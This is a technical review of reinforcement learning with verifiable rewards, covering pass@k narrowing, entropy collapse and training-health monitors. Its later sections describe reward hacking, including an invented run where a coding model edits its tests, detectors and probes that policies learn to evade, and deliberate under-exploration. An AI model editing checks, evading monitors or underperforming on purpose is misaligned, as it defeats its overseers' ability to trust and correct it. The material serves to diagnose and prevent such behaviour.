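Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether RLVR widens or narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it narrows the range. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models did better with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, declined.

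After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), more problems had a success rate near 100%, but more also had a rate of zero. The trained model could solve almost no problems that the original couldn't. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and doesn't give it new ones. They also found that the trained model's solutions were fairly probable under the original model, though they tested this on only two problems.

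Some of the original model's correct answers could have been lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues read the model's correct answers to problems that it rarely solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and for five of six on AIME. The pattern also appeared in coding, where a guess is unlikely to pass the tests.

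To test whether lower entropy explains the narrowing, researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched that of the original model. Its pass@k improved slightly, but the original still did better. Raising the temperature can restore entropy without restoring the lost solutions, because it flattens the distribution at every token, including those that should be nearly certain.

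Other researchers replied that longer training can expand the boundary, a claim for which Yang cites a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues. Yang tested ProRL v2, a model from that line of work. On physics problems, at the output limit used in its training, ProRL v2's whole gain came from finishing more answers within the limit. This doesn't refute the claim, because Yang sampled only eight answers per problem and the dispute is about what happens with hundreds.

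Chen and colleagues instead object that a fall in pass@256 can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, its estimated success rate is 12.5%, and 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but can still narrow the policy and make other problems harder to solve. In their experiment, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they updated the model only on problems with no successful rollouts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

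This experiment is good evidence that training can expand the boundary, but pass@256 is already at its maximum less often than claimed. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 0.5%, it has a 4% chance of succeeding at least once in eight rollouts. Its pass@256 on that problem is only 72%, which further training could still raise.

### Narrowing at the opening of a solution

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) studied where in a solution the narrowing happens. They used Countdown, the task of combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target, because a program can list every valid solution. They followed one PPO run and one GRPO run, both on 3-billion-parameter Qwen models, and took 320 samples per problem.

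| Run and checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

In the PPO run, the policy first broadened and then narrowed. Zhou and Li measure the narrowing from step 50, because the original model rarely wrote its answers in the required format. But the final model had a higher pass@256 than the original, so whether a run has narrowed the model can depend on which checkpoint a researcher starts from.

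Zhou and Li define the opening of a solution as its first number and operator. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, one solution opens with "4 ×" and another with "5 −". They scored the same valid solutions at an early and a late checkpoint. In the PPO run, the average log-probability per token fell by 4.50 in the opening and by 0.28 in the rest of the solution. In the GRPO run, it fell by 8.08 in the opening and by 0.71 in the rest.

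Training made the policy much less likely to start some solutions, but the policy could still complete many of them. At the end of the PPO run, it produced a valid solution of a chosen type 1.8% of the time. When Zhou and Li supplied the opening, this rose to 21.2%, compared with 11.3% for the step-50 policy given the same help, so training had made the model better at finishing solutions. They also tested 28 openings that had led to solutions at step 50 but never appeared in the final policy's sampled valid solutions. Given these openings, the final policy completed 52.9% of its attempts, about the same rate as at step 50.

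In the GRPO run, the entropy over the openings of valid solutions fell from 1.59 to 0.76 nats. Ordinary entropy logs would hardly show this, because in a 500-token output, a drop of that size in the opening lowers average token entropy by less than 0.002 nats.

Because the loss is so localised, general remedies did little. Raising the temperature to 1.0 increased the share of valid solutions found, from 11.1% to 12.7%, and lowered pass@1 slightly. Asking the model to use a different method had a similarly small effect. Blending some of the final model's later layers with their weights from step 50 worked better, raising the share to 15.2% without lowering pass@1.

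Countdown solutions are very short, so the opening matters more there than in most tasks. Zhou and Li found related changes in ordinary mathematics problems. The entropy of the first calculation fell by 30% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 41% in a 14-billion-parameter one. In one problem about baking cookies, the original 7-billion-parameter model worked backwards from the final total in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. After RLVR, none of the 64 samples did. The trained model still solved the problem, so pass@k would not have shown the loss of this method.

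### Why 2026 results differ

Results from 2026 point in both directions. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small OLMo model through 13 checkpoints and found that accuracy rose with both one and 256 attempts. In *What Broke & Why*, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did better with one attempt but worse with 64. The table compares them with the pairs that Zhou and Li tested on ordinary mathematics:

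| Source | Model | Change in pass@1 | pass@k before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangera and Gupta | OLMo-2, 1B | +3.3 points | 94.5% to 96.9% (k = 256) |
| *What Broke & Why* | Qwen3, 14B | +2.1 points | 66.7% to 63.3% (k = 64) |
| Zhou and Li | Qwen2.5, 7B | +13.1 points | 75.4% to 76.0% (k = 64) |
| Zhou and Li | Qwen2.5, 14B | +17 points | 77.4% to 77.4% (k = 64) |
| Zhou and Li | OLMo-3, 7B | +10.5 points | 78.4% to 82.8% (k = 64) |

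The decline in pass@64 in *What Broke & Why* may come from a single problem, since the two scores correspond to 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30. The paper nonetheless calls this result decisive evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't expand what a model can do. The OLMo-3 model had two other kinds of fine-tuning before RLVR, and the entropy of its first calculation fell by only about 10%. Its results show that single-attempt accuracy and pass@64 can improve together, but not which part of the earlier training made this possible.

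*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that pass@k depends mainly on problems with a success rate of about 1/k, so the hardest problems largely determine whether it rises or falls. Raising a problem's success rate from 30% to 90% adds 60 points to its pass@1 but leaves its pass@256 at practically 100%. Raising it from 0.1% to 1% adds less than one point to pass@1 but raises pass@256 from 23% to 92%, and a fall from 1% to 0.1% lowers pass@256 by the same amount. Training can therefore raise average accuracy a great deal while pass@256 either rises or falls.

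The effect also depends on the training data, the benchmark and the starting model. In the same paper, training a Qwen3 model on mathematics increased its coverage on the planning task BoxNet but reduced it on AIME 2024. Adding coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

A limit on output length can make training appear to expand the set of problems a model can solve. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) found that training lowered pass@256 from 51.2% to 48.3% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, while pass@256 rose from 63.3% to 64.2% in a 4-billion-parameter one. The larger model exceeded the length limit in 21.6% of its outputs before training and 1.2% afterwards, so it may have lost some solutions while gaining others just by finishing within the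 limit. Yang examined problems where training had helped at a limit of about 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the original models scored 44% and the trained models 68%, but the original models scored 80% when allowed 64,000 tokens.

Help from a stronger model can expand the boundary more clearly. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used 256 attempts per problem to find problems at or just beyond a model's limit. They fine-tuned the model on teacher-written solutions to about 20 of these problems, applied GRPO, and repeated the process for three rounds. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while RLVR alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions may account for much of the difference, so this is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning can discover without help. The result does show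 that GRPO doesn't always undo an expansion.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards, when it always chose the most likely token. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 sampled attempts at each. Training had therefore made the model reliable on problems it could already solve, though the paper also reports a modest improvement in reasoning after longer training. It is less clear whether an ability is new on harder problems, because a model can fail a problem in 64 attempts but solve it in 1,000.

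A single pass@k score also doesn't show which problems changed. If training makes ten problems solvable and ten others unsolvable, pass@k stays the same. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends counting the problems that the original model solved and the trained model no longer does. In its experiments on one model family and two mathematics benchmarks, a training method designed to protect rarely solved problems gained most of its advantage by keeping them solvable.

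## Reading the signals together

The probability of a wanted behaviour can stay near zero because the policy keeps repeating one wrong approach, or because it tries many approaches that all fail. Output entropy can be low because the policy has mastered its task or because it is stuck. Reading the two measurements together helps separate these cases, though each combination still needs a further check.

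| Pattern in the logs | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The wanted behaviour and the held-out score rise while entropy falls slowly | Probability is moving from failed outputs to successful ones | Pass@k, to see whether the policy can still solve what it solved before |
| The wanted behaviour stays near zero and entropy is low | The policy has settled on approaches that fail | Reward variance within groups, then pass@k against an earlier checkpoint |
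| The wanted behaviour stays near zero and entropy is high | The task is too hard, or the checker rejects correct answers | Rejected outputs, read by hand, then hundreds of samples on a few prompts |
| An unwanted behaviour grows while reward and entropy look normal | A flaw in the reward pays for the behaviour | A test that the policy can't influence |

### Following up each pattern

GRPO learns only from groups whose rewards differ, so the variance of rewards within a group is worth logging too. For rewards of 0 or 1, Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, give its expected value as

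p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

where p is the success rate on a prompt and g is the number of rollouts. With groups of eight, this is 0.22 at a success rate of 50% and 0.017 at 2%, where about 85% of groups contain no success. Below a success rate of 8.3%, more than half of all groups have identical rewards.

Reward variance adds information that entropy lacks. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues found that reward variance had a rank correlation of only −0.14 with entropy but 0.63 with task reward. Some of the link with task reward is arithmetic, because the variance of a pass/fail reward rises with the success rate until that rate reaches 50%.

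Aphale and Liu describe a run with low entropy and almost no success. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on worked solutions for between 1 and 5.8 epochs, then trained each version with GRPO. More fine-tuning raised the initial pass@1 from 15.1% to 18.7% but lowered entropy from 0.227 to 0.120 nats. During reinforcement learning, however, the least fine-tuned version did better, with pass@10 peaking at 80.6%, compared with 48.1% for the most fine-tuned version. In one run of the most fine-tuned version, pass@1 dropped from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200.

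Aphale and Liu's explanation is that the policy wrote nearly identical programs, so rewards no longer differed and learning stopped. The scores fit this poorly. If all attempts at a problem were copies, ten attempts would solve hardly more problems than one. At step 200, ten attempts solved 17.6% of problems, close to 18.3%, the highest pass@10 possible with a pass@1 of 2.0%. Aphale and Liu also measured entropy from the prompt alone, without generating an answer, so they could not see how much the rest of each program varied. Identical rewards explain why success stayed low better than why it fell, because a group of attempts with the same reward doesn't push the policy in any direction. This is why the table suggests checking pass@k even when low entropy seems conclusive.

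Verma (2026), in the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, gives an example of high entropy with no success. A 14-billion-parameter coding agent trained for 146 steps on bugs in real software without collapsing or learning, and Verma concludes that the task was too hard for a model of that size. A broken checker can produce the same logs, for instance by rejecting "0.5" when the stored answer is a fraction. High entropy can also accompany template collapse, in which the reasoning varies but ignores the prompt.

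A short flat stretch at the start is weak evidence of any of these problems. In another of Verma's runs, a 30-billion-parameter model went from 1.2% to 29.7% on held-out mathematics problems in 20 steps. Verma says the model appeared not to be learning for the first 19 steps, and that entropy gave the early sign that it was. But accuracy had already risen at least fourfold by step 10, so a held-out test at that point would have been enough to show the improvement.

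If entropy or reward changes abruptly, the software may also be the cause. Many systems generate rollouts with one program and compute updates with another, and the two can give the same token different probabilities. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) reports that this mismatch was often the earliest sign of a collapse. Verma measured a severe case, in which compressing the rollout program's weights to 4 bits put 18.6% of tokens outside the usual clipping limits.

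Behaviour counts can also change before reward does. In four search-agent runs by Verma, the number of search steps per question became erratic about 15 training steps before reward fell. Verma suggests treating 1.5 times the usual number as an alarm. All four runs used the same unsuccessful reward method, so the lead time and the multiplier probably don't generalize.

### A search agent and its health monitor

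Verma's clearest case of entropy collapse is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. With no entropy control, its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and learning stalled because its rollouts had become too similar. The run didn't crash, and a reward curve can look acceptable throughout such a decline.

Verma recommends a health monitor that combines three measurements: entropy averaged over the last three readings, the standard deviation of rewards averaged over the last ten, and the latest change in held-out score. If only entropy is below its floor, the monitor saves a checkpoint and issues a warning. It stops the run if reward variation is also below its floor and the held-out score hasn't improved. Hard faults, such as undefined numbers or exploding probability ratios, stop the run immediately.

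Verma arrived at this rule after one based on entropy ended a good run too early. The run was training a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics and stopped near step 50, with a held-out score of 0.586. After Verma resumed it, the score reached 0.653 by step 70 and then levelled off. Verma puts entropy in this family of runs at 0.05 to 0.08, about where the stalled search agent finished. A fixed floor of 0.10 would have flagged both runs, although the mathematics run was still improving. Successful training itself lowers entropy, so it can trigger such a floor.

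Thresholds also don't carry over between models. Aphale and Liu set a warning level of 0.18 nats for their Qwen model and say it isn't universal. Their most fine-tuned DeepSeek model started at 0.185, below the starting entropy of the best Qwen version, yet it trained about as well as the other DeepSeek versions. Even within the Qwen family, one checkpoint ranked second best on both warning signs, initial entropy and its early decline, but second worst on peak pass@10. Setting the threshold as a percentage of starting entropy doesn't solve the problem. The search agent stalled after losing 63% of its entropy, while the standard GRPO run by Jin and colleagues lost 95% and more than doubled its accuracy.

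Requiring several conditions avoids many false stops, but the held-out condition needs a large enough test. Suppose true accuracy rises from 49% to 51% between two evaluations on separate samples. The measured change is zero or negative about 27% of the time with 500 questions per evaluation, and 48% of the time with 36. Verma also ran into this problem when a search-agent score of 66.7% on about 36 questions dropped to 55.6% in one re-evaluation on 500 questions and 44.0% in another.

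More seriously, the monitor can miss reward hacking. Entropy and reward variation can both stay at healthy levels while a hack spreads, and in Verma's code a falling held-out score alone doesn't stop a run. Verma lists an automatic alarm for when reward and accuracy diverge as an open problem.

### An invented run

The following run is invented. A coding model trains with GRPO in groups of eight and earns a reward of 1 whenever the tests pass, even if it has edited them. At each checkpoint, the developer samples one program for each of 1,000 probe prompts, then counts working programs and edited tests. The error bars are 95% intervals. The developer measures held-out accuracy and pass@64 on 500 other problems whose tests the model can't edit, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

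| Step | Reward | Working programs | Edited tests | Entropy (nats) | Reward variance | Held-out accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 20% ± 2 | 0% (below 0.3%) | 0.40 | 0.09 | 18% | 62% |
| 100 | 0.38 | 38% ± 3 | 0.2% (0.1–0.7%) | 0.30 | 0.13 | 33% | 66% |
| 200 | 0.47 | 46% ± 3 | 1.2% (0.7–2.1%) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 40% | 66% |
| 300 | 0.71 | 36% ± 3 | 35% ± 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 37% | 63% |
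| 400 | 0.97 | 5% ± 1 | 92% ± 2 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 21% | 45% |

At step 0, the model can already solve some problems, and rewards vary enough for GRPO to learn. The variance is below the 0.14 that the formula gives when every problem has a 20% success rate, because some problems are much harder than others. The sample contains no edited tests, but if each training step uses 1,024 rollouts, an edit rate of 0.1% would still produce about one rewarded edit per step.

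By step 100, working programs and held-out accuracy have nearly doubled, and entropy has fallen by a quarter. Pass@64 hasn't dropped, so there is no sign of harmful narrowing. The run should continue, but the developer should read the two outputs with edited tests to see whether they are real exploits or labelling errors.

At step 200, reward, entropy and held-out accuracy all suggest that training has gone well again. Pass@64 is flat, so the policy is mostly becoming more reliable on problems it could already solve. But the number of edited tests has risen from two to twelve since step 100. If the rate of editing hadn't changed, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The log-odds of editing have risen by 1.8, while those of writing a working program have risen by 0.3. The developer should pause the run and fix the tests, even though editing adds only about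 0.01 to the average reward.

At step 300, reward has made its largest jump so far, all of it from cheating, since working programs have become less common. Entropy and reward variance still look healthy. Held-out accuracy is down 3 points, partly because the model has no tests to edit on those problems, but the drop is within the margin of error. Only the count of edited tests makes the problem obvious, and Verma's monitor would let the run continue.

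**Step 400.** Entropy is low, rewards hardly vary and held-out accuracy has clearly fallen, so with suitable floors the monitor would now stop the run. The counts gave a usable warning 200 steps earlier. Entropy and reward variance could look the same if 97% of the programs worked, so they can't distinguish mastery from cheating. The developer should repair the tests and go back to step 100 or 200. The model is somewhat less accurate at step 100, but it edits tests less often.

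### Blind spots that both signals share

A developer can't plot the rate of a behaviour that nobody has thought to count, and entropy may hardly react to it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls tracking individual features "whack-a-mole" and warns that a policy can adopt something like a flattering tone with little effect on the drift penalty. Suppose a flattering phrase appears in one output in 1,000, and training makes it appear in every output. This adds 6.9 nats of KL divergence per output, but only 0.007 nats per token if outputs are 1,000 tokens long.

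Reading random rollouts is the simplest way to find unlisted behaviours. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, automated part of this. In their system, a language model compares rollouts with control responses and lists unusual features. The system then merges duplicates and scores rollouts for each feature. This can find behaviours the developer hadn't thought of, but only if the language model detects them.

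A detector for a known behaviour can also miss new forms of it. Suppose a detector catches 95% of edited tests but only 10% of programs that hard-code the expected answers. At first, 30% of rollouts edit tests and none hard-code answers, so the measured rate of cheating is 28.5%. Later, 10% edit tests and 50% hard-code answers. The true rate has doubled to 60%, but the measured rate has fallen to 14.5%. Labelling a fresh sample by hand at several checkpoints would reveal the change.

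Such errors become more dangerous when the detector's output affects the reward. Wong and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in a coding environment where it could overwrite the test function, and they penalised outputs that a detector flagged. One detector was a language-model judge, and another was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. With either detector, the model still learned to hack in most of the ten runs.

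In runs with the judge, 29% of hacks had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in runs without a detector. Explanations made the judge slightly more likely to miss a hack, but the correlation was only −0.03, so they account for little of its failure. In runs with the probe, the policy first adopted hacks that the probe already misjudged. After hacking became dominant, shifts in the model's activations also lowered the probe's scores.

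Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by flipping correct labels at random. The simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real detectors that were at least as accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern for a policy to exploit, so a detector's initial accuracy poorly predicts how well it will work as part of the reward.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes the same problem in tasks where a detector can flag only some of the hacks. When the reward penalises flagged hacks, policies learn to use unflagged ones at a high rate. A developer relying on that detector would think the hacking had stopped. The researchers chose tasks with this weakness, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often it does. Deng and colleagues try to forecast hacking before training partly because penalising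 it could teach models to hide it.

Entropy also stops working as a diagnostic if the objective rewards it. In one of Verma's search-agent runs, a large entropy bonus made the policy produce incoherent text, so high entropy no longer indicated useful exploration. A developer who trains on any of these measures needs another measure that never affects the reward. For a behaviour, that could be a second detector, preferably one that makes different mistakes from the first.

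Finally, results from a probe set apply only to prompts like those in it. If a behaviour appears only on prompts of a kind the set leaves out, the measured rate will be zero however many outputs the developer samples. Useful abilities can disappear unnoticed in the same way. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and it got better at problems like those in training. But its score on AIME problems, when it reasoned at length before each answer, fell from 45.8% to 22.2%. Verma warns that the same model can look fine when tested without that reasoning.

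A model might also under-sample a behaviour on purpose, so a flat curve does not prove that the model is incapable of it. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility.
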